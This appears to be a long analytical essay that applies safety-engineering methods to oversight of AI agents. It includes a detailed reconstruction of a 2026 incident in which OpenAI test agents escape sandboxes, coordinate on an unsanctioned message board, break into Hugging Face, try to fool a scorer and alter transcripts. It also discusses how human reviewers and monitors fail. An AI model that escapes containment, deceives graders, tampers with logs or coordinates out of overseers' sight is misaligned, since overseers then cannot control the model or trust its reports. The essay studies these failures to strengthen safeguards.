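This is plausible, but some of the increase is almost automatic, because a user who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing, while one who has switched approvals off can only interrupt it. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users were supplying missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data shows that experienced users still give the agent some attention, but not how many dangerous actions they catch.

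Skill seems to matter. In the study of 400,000 sessions, a model rated each user's expertise at the task from the transcript. Sessions that ran into trouble still reached a verified success 15% of the time when the user was an expert, compared with 4% when the user was a novice. Novices abandoned 19% of troubled sessions, and everyone else abandoned 5% to 7%. Recovering from a visible problem is easier than noticing a hidden one, so the benefit for oversight could be larger or smaller. Experts also have more to read, since a typical expert prompt produced about 3,200 words of output and a typical novice prompt about 600. If Mitchell and colleagues are right about skill loss, a company would be eroding the skills of the people best able to rescue a failing task.

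### Safeguards that weaken together

Tired reviewers would matter less if the other safeguards stayed strong. But the gradual drift that Carlucci and colleagues describe can leave several safeguards less well tuned and less independent of one another.

Suppose the appointment company has a busy spring and its agents start submitting twice as many changes. The reviewer spends half as long on each. The monitor model raises so many alarms about database queries that the safety team mutes that category. Workers need live data for urgent repairs, so the team grants a few exceptions to the access rules. Each decision makes sense to the person who makes it, and all of them result from the busy spring.

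The combined effect is larger than any of the separate ones. Suppose three safeguards can each stop a leak, each misses 10% of attempts, and their errors are independent. One attempt in a thousand gets past all three. If each safeguard's miss rate doubles to 20%, eight attempts in a thousand get through (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), which is eight times as many.

The safeguards can also stop being independent. A hurried reviewer may begin to approve anything the automatic check has passed, and so catch nothing the check missed. Only two effective safeguards then remain, and 4% of attempts succeed, forty times the original rate.

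Muting a category of alarms lowers the weekly count, so the safety team may mistakenly conclude that the agents are behaving better. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents outpace their reviewers, and warns that it can be reached long before any particular failure gets past them.

Claude Code's settings show how exceptions accumulate. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking, and Anthropic found the share growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Some of these rules are very broad. Anthropic gives 5% for rules that allow any shell command, and another 43% for rules that let the agent run a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission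 requests switched off. A company whose policy required human approval of commands could therefore have had very little of it in practice.

A change of model can have a similar effect overnight. One hazard on Carlucci and colleagues' list is that safeguards don't match the actual capabilities or autonomy of the model in use. Suppose the appointment company set its monitor's threshold using transcripts from last year's model. The new model words its explanations differently, so the monitor might flag three times as many harmless sessions, or miss half the harmful ones it used to catch. The people who wrote the access rules may also have assumed that agents can't do something the new model does easily.

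The reviewer's experience goes out of date at the same time. Over the 18 months that Mittal and colleagues studied, the share of complaints about ignored instructions and plans fell from 31% to 21%, while the share about agents that ran on or wasted resources grew. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models got better at following instructions and people gave them bigger tasks. A reviewer who had learned to check whether the agent followed instructions would have been checking for a shrinking share of the problems people reported.

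Carlucci and colleagues' constraint requires safeguards to match or exceed the deployed model's capabilities and autonomy "at all times". This is hard to meet because a company can't tune a monitor to a model it hasn't yet observed. The company could first run the new model on old tasks and compare the alarms, but nobody can be sure the constraint holds while the model runs on a temporary permission before its full audit.

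### Fewer and better-placed decisions

If attention is scarce, a company might do better to ask people to approve fewer actions. OpenAI gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by its coding agents, of which 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox and needed no approval. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted somebody. An automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. After the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. At one minute per decision, people would spend three minutes on approvals instead of 12 hours.

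People currently seem to focus their oversight in the wrong places. In Anthropic's February study, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. If a person approved only those, a session with 360 actions would need about three approvals. But Claude made these classifications from single tool calls, and an action that looks reversible on its own may become irreversible once other agents have built on it.

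People appear to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, but only 3% of requests to run a command. Users may reject a plan because it isn't to their taste, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how much danger they catch. Approving a plan also doesn't check how the agent carries it out, and departures from the expected or agreed course made up 11.5% of the failures in the Reddit posts. A company that moves approval from commands to plans therefore still needs a way to compare the plan with what the agent did.

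Reducing the number of requests may not be enough to restore reviewers' attention, either. Testers early in a session were about as fresh as reviewers get, yet they approved roughly 83% of the dangerous commands. If that rate carried over to real work, cutting the number of requests would raise the catch rate from 5% to 17%, which is still far too low for a last line of defence. The main hope behind these designs is that reviewers will look much more closely at requests an automatic check has already marked as suspicious, but neither Anthropic's experiment nor OpenAI's snapshot tested this.

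Rare requests also cause problems. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who seldom intervene lose track of the situation, and someone who sees three actions out of 10,000 may not know what led up to them. Users may also want agents to ask more often than they do now. The Reddit posts contained 276 complaints about agents that took a consequential step without asking, and 81 about agents that asked unnecessarily. People are more likely to post about a deleted database than an extra click, so the true balance is uncertain.

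This evidence strongly supports taking people out of routine approvals, where they catch very little. It gives weaker support for relying on the few decisions still left to them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, and its classifier let through 11% of the planted commands, none of which would have reached a person.

Mitchell and colleagues list several ways to improve the remaining decisions. Besides forming their own view before they read the agent's, reviewers can work in shifts, regularly do the underlying task without AI, and have no stake in the output they approve. The company can also plant known errors to test whether reviewers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that a manager could misuse the scores to judge employees.

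To judge a post to an outside site well, the appointment company's reviewer would need to see the exact rows leaving the company, next to the result of a fresh query for those customers in the live database. Spotting three real names would then take a few seconds and no special skill. About once a month, the company could plant a similar post with made-up customers that the query shows as real, and count how often the reviewer stops it.

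## An accident traced through the layers: OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to do this. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected the break-in to its agents on 20 July.

CAST, the STAMP method for analysing a past accident, starts, like STPA, with the loss, the constraints and the layers of control. The analyst then asks what each layer was responsible for, what information it had, what assumptions it acted on, and why its decisions made sense at the time. The last question keeps the analyst from judging people by facts that emerged later. OpenAI and METR, which investigated at OpenAI's request, both published reports on 26 August. Together, the reports cover most of the layers.

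The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran the test internally, in sandboxes without direct internet access. For the test, it switched off the classifiers that block hacking in its public products, because they would have hidden what the models could do. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often OpenAI's public products would behave this way. In preliminary experiments with the software and instructions of its Codex product, OpenAI found that the tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its former level.

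### The loss and the constraints

Hugging Face lost control of private data and some of its live systems. The agents ran commands on 41 of its servers, collected credentials for its internal services and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, though OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

The hazard was that an agent could act on computers outside its test. Three constraints follow from it:

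- An agent may act only on the systems assigned to its test.
- Agents working on separate tasks may not exchange information.
- If an agent breaks either limit, somebody must find out and stop it before it harms an outsider.

One shared service weakened the first two. The agents needed to install software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch packages from Artifactory, a package store that it hosted itself and that could reach the internet. Many agents also used the same login. As METR understands it, the product was never designed to keep its users' activity separate. According to OpenAI, the agents built their first message board in it without exploiting any flaw, so that part of the accident involved no broken component. The agents later exploited flaws to reach the internet and to take over the service.

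### Ten weeks of signals

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew and did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One agent, in a training run, left a note in Artifactory asking others for a missing file | OpenAI describes no response |
| About 26 May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet through Artifactory | An internal team noticed both |
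| 26 June | Agents gained administrator access to Artifactory | OpenAI describes no response that day |
| 27 June | Agents scanned the research network | A security alert led staff to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic made Artifactory fail | A second alert led responders to the administrator-level break-in; they took the service offline and rebuilt it |
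| 7 July | Agents began new ExploitGym runs | OpenAI had approved the restart |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Nobody at OpenAI appears to have noticed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the break-in; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
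| 19 July | Agents gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | A third alert led OpenAI to start stopping the runs |
| 20 July | | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies compared evidence |

The alert of 27 June was probably the best chance to prevent the loss. Two weeks before the break-in, staff had traced suspicious activity to the right test and had found the message board. The alert is easy to miss because OpenAI describes it in the body of the technical report but leaves it out of the table of key events at the end. The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also skips from 26 June to 4 July.

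### What each layer believed

The agents had instructions to use only the specified weakness. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left the exact prompt out of its report, but METR describes the instructions as clear on this point and says they included a warning that any other approach would fail.

Some of the tasks had no solution. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden answers without doing the tasks. They expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. But OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the answer it already had.

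METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for solutions. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because the two motives overlap and METR's researchers had no time to check in detail how the agents were classified. Whichever motive was stronger, the agents had a wrong process model of the layer that judged them.

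The first people to notice anything were the team that saw the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. OpenAI does not name the team or say whom the team told. There are at least two possibilities: the team raised a concern that led to no action, or it saw an oddity in a training run and raised no concern.

The on-call staff of 27 June knew more. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons for letting the run continue. Because the run was a test of hacking ability, the staff may have taken an alarm about hacking as a sign that the test was working.

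The leaders of the response on 5 July knew that somebody had taken over Artifactory, but according to OpenAI, the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to them. Their repairs therefore addressed the takeover. They removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator rights, and reported it to the company that makes Artifactory. The rebuild erased the message board, but only as a side effect. The tests resumed on 7 July, and an agent was on the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

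The repair covered only the service. Agents running on the research model had trained during the weeks when the first message board and the internet access were available, and OpenAI later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply over one of the training runs behind that model. Deleting the messages did not change what the model had learned. The leaders' process model contained only a damaged service, so they had good reason to think the danger was over.

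This resembles the O-ring problem on *Challenger*, where people in the programme knew about a weakness that the layer making the launch decision didn't know about. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, argues that each group at OpenAI and Hugging Face saw only part of the incident, and that part suggested its own kind of response. A researcher reading a transcript sees odd behaviour by a model, an operator sees a service fail, and a security tool registers suspicious logins. Singh also cites the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of *Challenger*, in which each decision to proceed became a reason to accept the next problem. The decisions of 27 June and 7 July fit that pattern, but whether the first influenced the second is unknown because OpenAI hasn't published its reasoning for either.

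Higher still, the company's leadership misjudged what the agents could do. Brockman, OpenAI's president, writes in *The Defender's Window* that the incident showed "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models". Someone who doubts that an agent can get out of a sandbox will treat an alarm from inside it as minor. OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee oversaw the investigation and repairs, but it does not report what either body knew before 19 July.

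Hugging Face supplied the feedback that OpenAI's own layers had not. Even then, OpenAI asked on 17 July whether it was one of the victims. Three days later, OpenAI staff found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced, and Hugging Face reported that it had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory during its own investigation. Each company had held part of the evidence, but they had no routine channel for combining it.

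### A hierarchy that nobody authorised

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

About ten hours after that first request, another agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself. The first agent handed over its notes, and the new agent began to organise the others. It sent hundreds of assignments, around 10% of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often split the work and passed parts on. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with this one. Most of its assignments concerned ways to fool the scorer. Other agents led the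 attack on Hugging Face.

This agent acted as a supervising agent, but no authorised controller above it knew it was supervising anyone. OpenAI instructed each agent separately to use only the specified weakness. Other agents then gave out assignments that conflicted with that instruction, and the agents usually followed the assignments. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined the attack, most of them quickly. Many recognised that it was outside their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

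OpenAI traces part of this to training. It trains models to share work through an official collaboration tool, and it believes the habit spread to unapproved channels. In some training runs, agents earned rewards for improvising such channels. OpenAI also found that agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents.

Agents could issue their own control actions on the board, posting HOLD to make others wait, VETO to block a proposal, or GO to release it. Sometimes these commands enforced a sensible limit. When one agent asked permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the message as manipulation of a real person, and the first complied. At other times the commands were a formality, as when an agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. In a case OpenAI describes, an agent stopped because Hugging Face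 was not its target, and another answered with GO and a six-minute deadline.

Agents also interfered with one another. Some overwrote shared files despite a HOLD. One accidentally posted under another agent's name, which set off an unwanted action. At least 19 agents then adopted digital signatures to prove who had written each message, but METR found one agent that acted on a signed message without checking the signature. These are familiar problems of overlapping controllers. METR finds it hard to say how much the coordination helped the agents overall.

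Working as a group clearly helped the agents in one respect. The organising agent appointed recruiters, who persuaded agents with little budget left to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. The results went to the other agents on the board. An isolated agent gains nothing from an experiment that ends its run, so this kind of learning depended on the group.

A diagram of the intended control structure would have shown OpenAI controlling each agent, with no lines between the agents. The actual structure had an extra layer of command that reported to other agents instead of to people.

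### Whether any agent alerted a person

METR searched all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to tell a human about the hacking or cheating, or considered doing so. It found between three and six that considered it, and none that followed through.

Some of these agents decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. "We can notify? No user," one reasoned after it found evidence of the breach. According to METR, the agents did not look for a way to report either. A few raised their concerns on the message board, which they treated as the proper authority. One of them found a private key in some logs and called on the other agents to contain the problem urgently.

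OpenAI's researchers lacked an upward channel, like Leveson's operations manager, who can't tell whether the operators follow instructions. Judging by how few of these agents thought of telling anyone, most would not have used a reporting channel. But three did think of it, and one credible report before 11 July might have been enough. An easy way to report that a task was impossible could have done more, since so many agents went to the board because their tasks were impossible. OpenAI describes the difficult tasks as having no safe exit.

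### Two accounts of the altered transcripts

METR found false entries in at least 96 of the transcripts it examined, or about 7%. All the false entries it found were small and obviously tests. The agents wanted to fool the automated scorer, and METR saw almost no reasoning about deceiving people. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but METR found none that managed to rewrite an earlier entry.

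OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see.

Both statements could be true. OpenAI may keep one record for its graders and monitors and have given METR another. Or the log may accurately record information that was already false when it arrived. At Three Mile Island, the indicator light correctly showed that the valve no longer had power, but the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, when it was stuck open. If something similar happened here, a monitor that relied on the log could be misled even though nobody had tampered with it. Only the first explanation would be reassuring, and OpenAI doesn't say which it means.

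METR and OpenAI could check different things. METR had the transcripts and a copy of the message board, so it could compare what agents announced with their transcripts. It had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and relied on the company's assurance that nothing had been cut from the transcripts. OpenAI could inspect the logging systems, but it vouches only for the attempts it observed and doesn't describe how it checked them.

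METR's 7% figure is probably too low, because its search missed at least one agent that researchers knew had altered its record. METR also can't rule out tampering that left no trace, though it thinks it would then have seen some partly successful attempts as well. The message board is a slightly weaker source than it appears, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the cluster it ran on. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had materially changed the board, but its investigation did not extend to that day.

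### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed Artifactory from this research environment and now requires risky model code to run in isolated virtual machines, surrounded by two separate layers of network controls. The new design allows for the possibility that any single layer may fail, which is right because one shared service let the agents through in this accident. OpenAI is also using its own models to look for weaknesses before its agents find them.

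Monitoring is the larger change. OpenAI already used models to read agents' reasoning, but mostly for its employees' coding agents rather than for research runs. A monitor that only reads the transcript wouldn't distort a measurement of hacking ability the way a classifier that blocks hacking would, so the need for that measurement doesn't explain the gap. OpenAI has since extended this monitoring to training and evaluation of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every run in which a model can use tools.

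OpenAI now aims for the system to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. It also expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. The most serious alarms page somebody at any hour, and OpenAI is working on software that ends a test if nobody answers.

The events of 19 July give a rough idea of the harm this could prevent. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of the machine running their container. If the teams had used the full 30 minutes twice, the pause would have come at about 13:03, before the agents began stealing the secrets at 14:43.

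An hour can also be too long. On 11 July, the first confirmed leak of Hugging Face's internal credentials came at 04:38, and by 05:04 the credentials were on the message board, where hundreds of agents could use them. An alarm triggered by the leak would have given people 26 minutes to respond. The limits work for a loss like this only if the monitor reacts to an earlier sign.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team "more than a day" before the breach. The dates make this plausible. Agents were back on the internet more than three days before the first leak, and their new message board was active for about two and a half days. The agents were also candid in their reasoning, and monitors work best under that condition.

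But the claim is a single sentence that doesn't give the alarm's exact time, its trigger or the number of false alarms the same settings would produce. OpenAI also used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' ability to find this kind of behaviour, at least in its retrospective reviews. If the deployed monitor benefited too, it was partly being tested on an incident it had been improved to detect. False alarms matter here because the company ran tens of thousands of agents at once. Suppose it runs 20,000, and the monitor wrongly raises a serious alarm on one in a thousand. Examining those 20 alarms one after another, at 30 minutes each, would take ten hours. Staff under that pressure could start closing alarms too quickly.

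The claim also addresses only part of what went wrong. Security staff received alerts on 27 June and 5 July, before the break-in, but the tests continued. Paging someone earlier would have helped only if that person had stopped the run.

The rule about pausing is therefore the most important of the changes. Staff must now pause a run unless they can show that the alarm is false, whereas in June they could let it continue without showing this. Had the rule been in force on 27 June, it should have halted the test, because the activity was real and staff had already traced it. Staff could still make a familiar mistake and call an alarm false when the hacking is real but appears to be part of the test. OpenAI's planned list of escalation triggers would make that less likely, because it includes attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, whatever the agents'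 task.

OpenAI also promises to decide which teams must take part in a response, and who may pause a run or approve its restart. Much of this was still in preparation in August, and the technical report does not name anyone to make these decisions. Singh proposes a stricter process, in which a safety team would review the findings of both research and security staff before any restart and could refuse approval even if the damaged service had been repaired. The company would also have to record its reasons. On 7 July, such a review might have brought together the team from May, the on-call staff from June and the leaders who were about to restart the tests.

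### The outermost layer

Outside investigators are the layer furthest from the agents, and they depend on the company for nearly all their feedback. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. The agreement excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own cluster, the effectiveness of the safeguards, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and repairs. METR could therefore explain why agents joined the attack, but it could not examine why people let the tests continue. A CAST analysis needs both explanations, and it has only OpenAI's account of why the tests continued.

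OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, down from over a hundred in METR's private version, and withheld some details of the agents' budgets and of how the research model was trained. METR states that, except where it says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR stands by its findings, but acknowledges that wanting companies to keep inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction choices. A layer that relies on the goodwill of the company it oversees has a reason to soften its reports, much as a worker agent does when its supervisor ranks it by results.

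METR got much better evidence by persisting. OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. When METR traced a sample of messages back to their authors, it found that these transcripts covered only a minority of the activity. OpenAI repeated the check, put the share at roughly 30%, and invited the researchers back to study a nearly complete set. On that last visit they discovered the altered transcripts, which became one of the main findings of their report.

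Since then, both companies have given outsiders a more regular role. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same level of access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes narrower access. Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,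 welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the terms do not meet Altman's commitment.

The pilots do move outsiders closer to where this accident began. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour, because it arose much earlier in development. A pre-release test would not have included the research model anyway, because OpenAI never planned to release it.

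Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which six people will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own controls during training, testing and internal use. Apollo may also explain publicly what limits it worked under, so readers can judge what it means when Apollo doesn't discuss a subject. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour.

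An OpenAI team found the message board in May, and on-call staff found it again in June, but the tests continued. Assessors with these remits might also have found it in May. To learn why the tests continued, though, they would need to see what happens to an alarm after someone reads it, and neither Apollo's four areas of study nor Transluce's review is about that.

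## Specifying feedback so that constraints hold

The people who restarted OpenAI's tests on 7 July didn't know what the agents' message board meant, although colleagues had seen it weeks earlier. A company can try to prevent such gaps by deciding in advance which facts each controller needs and who must supply them. STPA includes a procedure for choosing those facts, and supervisory control theory, a branch of control engineering, has an exact test of whether a report contains enough of them.

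### From an unsafe command to a required report

In Thomas's formal version of STPA, the analyst splits the context of each unsafe control action into variables, each with a few possible values, and checks every combination for a hazard.

When the appointment company's supervising agent assigns a task on the test database, the context has two variables: whether the customers in the database are real or invented, and whether the worker can post to outside sites. The assignment is hazardous in only one of the four combinations, when the customers are real and the worker can post. To avoid that case, the supervising agent has to know both values, so the control structure needs a feedback path for each.

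The original structure had neither, because the supervising agent's only feedback was the workers' reports. An analyst who followed the procedure would probably have found this gap before anybody refilled the database.

The procedure also identifies facts that a controller does not need. Suppose the analyst adds a third variable, whether a customer is waiting for the repair. The assignment is hazardous in two of the eight resulting combinations, and those two differ only in whether a customer is waiting. The supervising agent can satisfy the constraint without that fact, so the report can leave it out.

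Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations. Software can generate and sort them, but somebody has to think of the variables first.

### A specification for the appointment company

A feedback path needs a more detailed specification than a line on a diagram. The table specifies five facts that the company's controllers need. It assumes that the company has added a gateway, a program that every outgoing message must pass through.

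| Fact, and who needs it | Source | Accuracy | Maximum delay | Independence from the worker | If no answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the test database holds real customers (supervising agent) | A query that compares it with the live database | Must find every real customer; may wrongly flag a few invented ones | Checked just before each assignment | Full: the worker can't run or edit the query | Treat the data as real |
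| Whether the worker can post to outside sites (supervising agent) | The gateway's list of permissions | Exact | Checked just before each assignment | Full | Assume that it can |
| Whether the worker has read a customer record (gateway) | The database's access log | Must include every read | Before the message leaves | Full, if the worker can't write to the log | Hold the message |
| Whether the monitor model has read the transcript behind a change (reviewer) | The monitor's completion record | Must cover the transcript up to the last command | Before approval | Partial: the worker writes some of the transcript | Leave the change waiting |
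| Whether an urgent repair has finished (safety team) | An automatic check of the live service | May be wrong briefly | Ten minutes | Partial: the worker can change the service | End the permission at a fixed time |

The accuracy column separates the two kinds of error because one does more harm than the other. If the query in the first row flags an invented customer as real, it delays a task, but if it misses a real customer, that person's address may end up on a public website.

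The maximum delay depends on how quickly the fact can change. Suppose the query ran only at midnight and an engineer refilled the database at nine in the morning. At four assignments an hour, the supervising agent would assign 60 tasks before the next query. Even querying just before each assignment leaves a small gap, since somebody could refill the database a minute later. The company could close this gap by numbering each version of the data and having the database refuse any worker whose assignment names an old version.

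*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) describes a program that approves or refuses each action an agent proposes. Some facts are much easier for this program to obtain than others. It receives the result of a tool call automatically because it made the call, and the company can arrange for human approvals to take effect only through the program. For other events, such as an incident, a finished software rollout or a refilled database, it depends on reports from whoever knows about them. If nobody reports that a database was refilled, nothing in the program's records looks wrong.

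Gu and Zhu suggest that the program should request information. Before it approves a software release, for instance, it can query the system that would have information about a release freeze. Queries also make silence easier to interpret. If a channel carries messages only when something changes, silence could mean that nothing has changed or that the channel is broken. A query that gets no answer has clearly failed, and the controller can follow the last column of the table.

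Somebody also has to use the feedback. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) applied a modified STPA to an app that recommends hiking trails. They listed 1,159 hazards with help from GPT-4o, then merged them into 50. One was that nobody could monitor the app's performance in one place, so they added a dashboard. When they analysed the dashboard, they found that nothing required an operator to look at it. The table therefore names a controller for every fact.

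### When "task done" is enough

The control engineers Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham introduced supervisory control theory in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987) and surveyed it in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989). The theory concerns systems that produce separate events, such as a machine breaking down or a message going out. A supervisor watches the events and can prevent some of them.

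Let L be the set of all histories the system could produce, where a history is a sequence of events. Let K be the set of histories that the constraint allows. K contains at least one history, along with every earlier stage of any history it contains.

A supervisor can enforce K only if K is controllable. For every history s in K and every event u that the supervisor can't prevent,

if su is in L, then su is in K.

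An unpreventable event must never turn an allowed history into a forbidden one. Ramadge and Wonham illustrate this with a cat and a mouse in a five-room maze, where the supervisor can close every door except one of the cat's. In their solution, the supervisor acts early by keeping the mouse shut in its room as soon as the cat leaves its own.

The appointment company would need to act early too if its workers could send messages without going through the gateway. Nobody could stop a worker from sending a message once it had read a customer record, so the company would have to prevent it from reading the record or not give it the task.

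The supervisor must also have enough information. Let P(s) be what it sees of the history s, with unseen events left out. K is observable if, for any two histories s and s′ in K with P(s) = P(s′), and any event e,

if se is in K and s′e is in L, then s′e is in K.

So two histories that look the same to the supervisor must never require opposite decisions about the same event. Feng Lin and Wonham set out this condition in *On observability of discrete-event systems* (1988). By the resulting theorem, a supervisor that sees only P(s) can hold the system to exactly K if and only if K is controllable and observable. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) still states the theorem in essentially this form.

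Suppose a worker at the appointment company ends each task with a report that contains only the words "task done", and may then send a message to somebody outside. The constraint is that no message may go out after the worker has read a customer record. Two histories are possible before the message:

- s: the worker finishes the task.
- s′: the worker reads a customer record and finishes the task.

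The supervising agent can't tell s from s′ because the only report it receives is "task done". But a message is allowed after s and forbidden after s′, so the constraint isn't observable. If five of the day's 100 tasks involve a customer record, the supervising agent can let through all 100 messages and risk five leaks, or block all 100 and lose 95 harmless ones. A more capable supervising agent would face the same choice, because the report doesn't contain the information it needs.

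The problem is solved if every report includes a reliable database log entry showing whether the worker read a customer record. The two histories then look different, and the supervising agent can block the five forbidden messages each day and release the other 95. If the entry is sometimes wrong, the histories look alike in those cases, and the agent can no longer guarantee that it blocks every forbidden message. If the log misses one read in a hundred, the company should expect one forbidden message to get through about every 20 days.

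The theorem covers only exact enforcement, so a company that can't add the field can still be safe if it blocks more than the constraint requires. But there may be several ways to do this, and none is necessarily the best. Ramadge and Wonham therefore suggest a stricter condition, called normality, under which the supervisor can always tell from what it sees whether the history so far is allowed. Every constraint has a largest normal part, and the supervisor can enforce the controllable part of that.

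They apply this to two vehicles on a one-way track with four sections, where the vehicles must never share a section. One of the movements between sections has no detector. The policy they compute keeps the second vehicle at the station until the first has reached the last section, and it never uses one of the stoplights. The policy is safe but rules out some movements that would not have caused a collision.

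The theorem comes from work on machines and transport, and the "task done" example applies it to AI agents. Gu and Zhu have applied the broader theory to agents built on language models. However, their program has to observe every event that matters to the constraint, and they leave partial observation to later work.

Delay makes the problem harder. *Supervisor Localization of Timed Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation and Communication Delay* (2016) gives a version of the theorem that requires a timed form of observability. In practice, a field is useful only if it arrives before the message is sent.

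### Several controllers, each with part of the facts

A company usually has more than one controller that could stop an action, and Ramadge and Wonham extend the theorem to this case. For every forbidden step, at least one controller that can block it must be able to tell from its own observations alone that the step is forbidden.

The appointment company's monitor model doesn't satisfy this condition, because it can't block anything. The reviewer can stop a worker but may not know that the worker has read a customer record until an alarm arrives.

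Controllers can also fail to enforce a constraint when each can act but has only part of the information needed. Suppose the constraint forbids a worker's messages only when they go to outside addresses after the worker has read a record. The program guarding the database records what the worker has read but not where its message is going, while the program guarding the mail receives the address but not the worker's reading history. Either could hold the message, but neither has enough information to identify it as forbidden. One must send its information to the other before the message leaves.

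A company can check its control structure diagram by naming, for each forbidden action, one controller that can both recognise the action and stop it in time. If one controller can recognise it but only another can stop it, the company needs a channel between them with a specified maximum delay.

### Keeping a guarantee across layers

The higher layers of a company can't follow every command, so they work with a simplified model of what the agents do. The model might include assignments, messages and reviews, but leave out individual searches and file edits. Engineers also use simplified models when a full one is too large to analyse. For example, eight workers that can each be in ten states have 100 million joint states.

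A simplified model may hide a distinction that the constraint depends on. *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* (Miao, Komenda and colleagues, 2026) studies observation consistency, a condition that preserves observability when engineers simplify a model. The condition requires that whenever two simplified histories look the same to the upper controller, at least one pair of corresponding full histories also looks the same to the lower controller.

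Suppose the database log records every read of a customer record, but the reviewer's summary leaves out the log. The reviewer can't tell which tasks involved a customer record, while the lower layer always can, so the condition fails. The company already has the information and can fix the problem by including it in the summary. If the log itself were missing, the company would need a new sensor.

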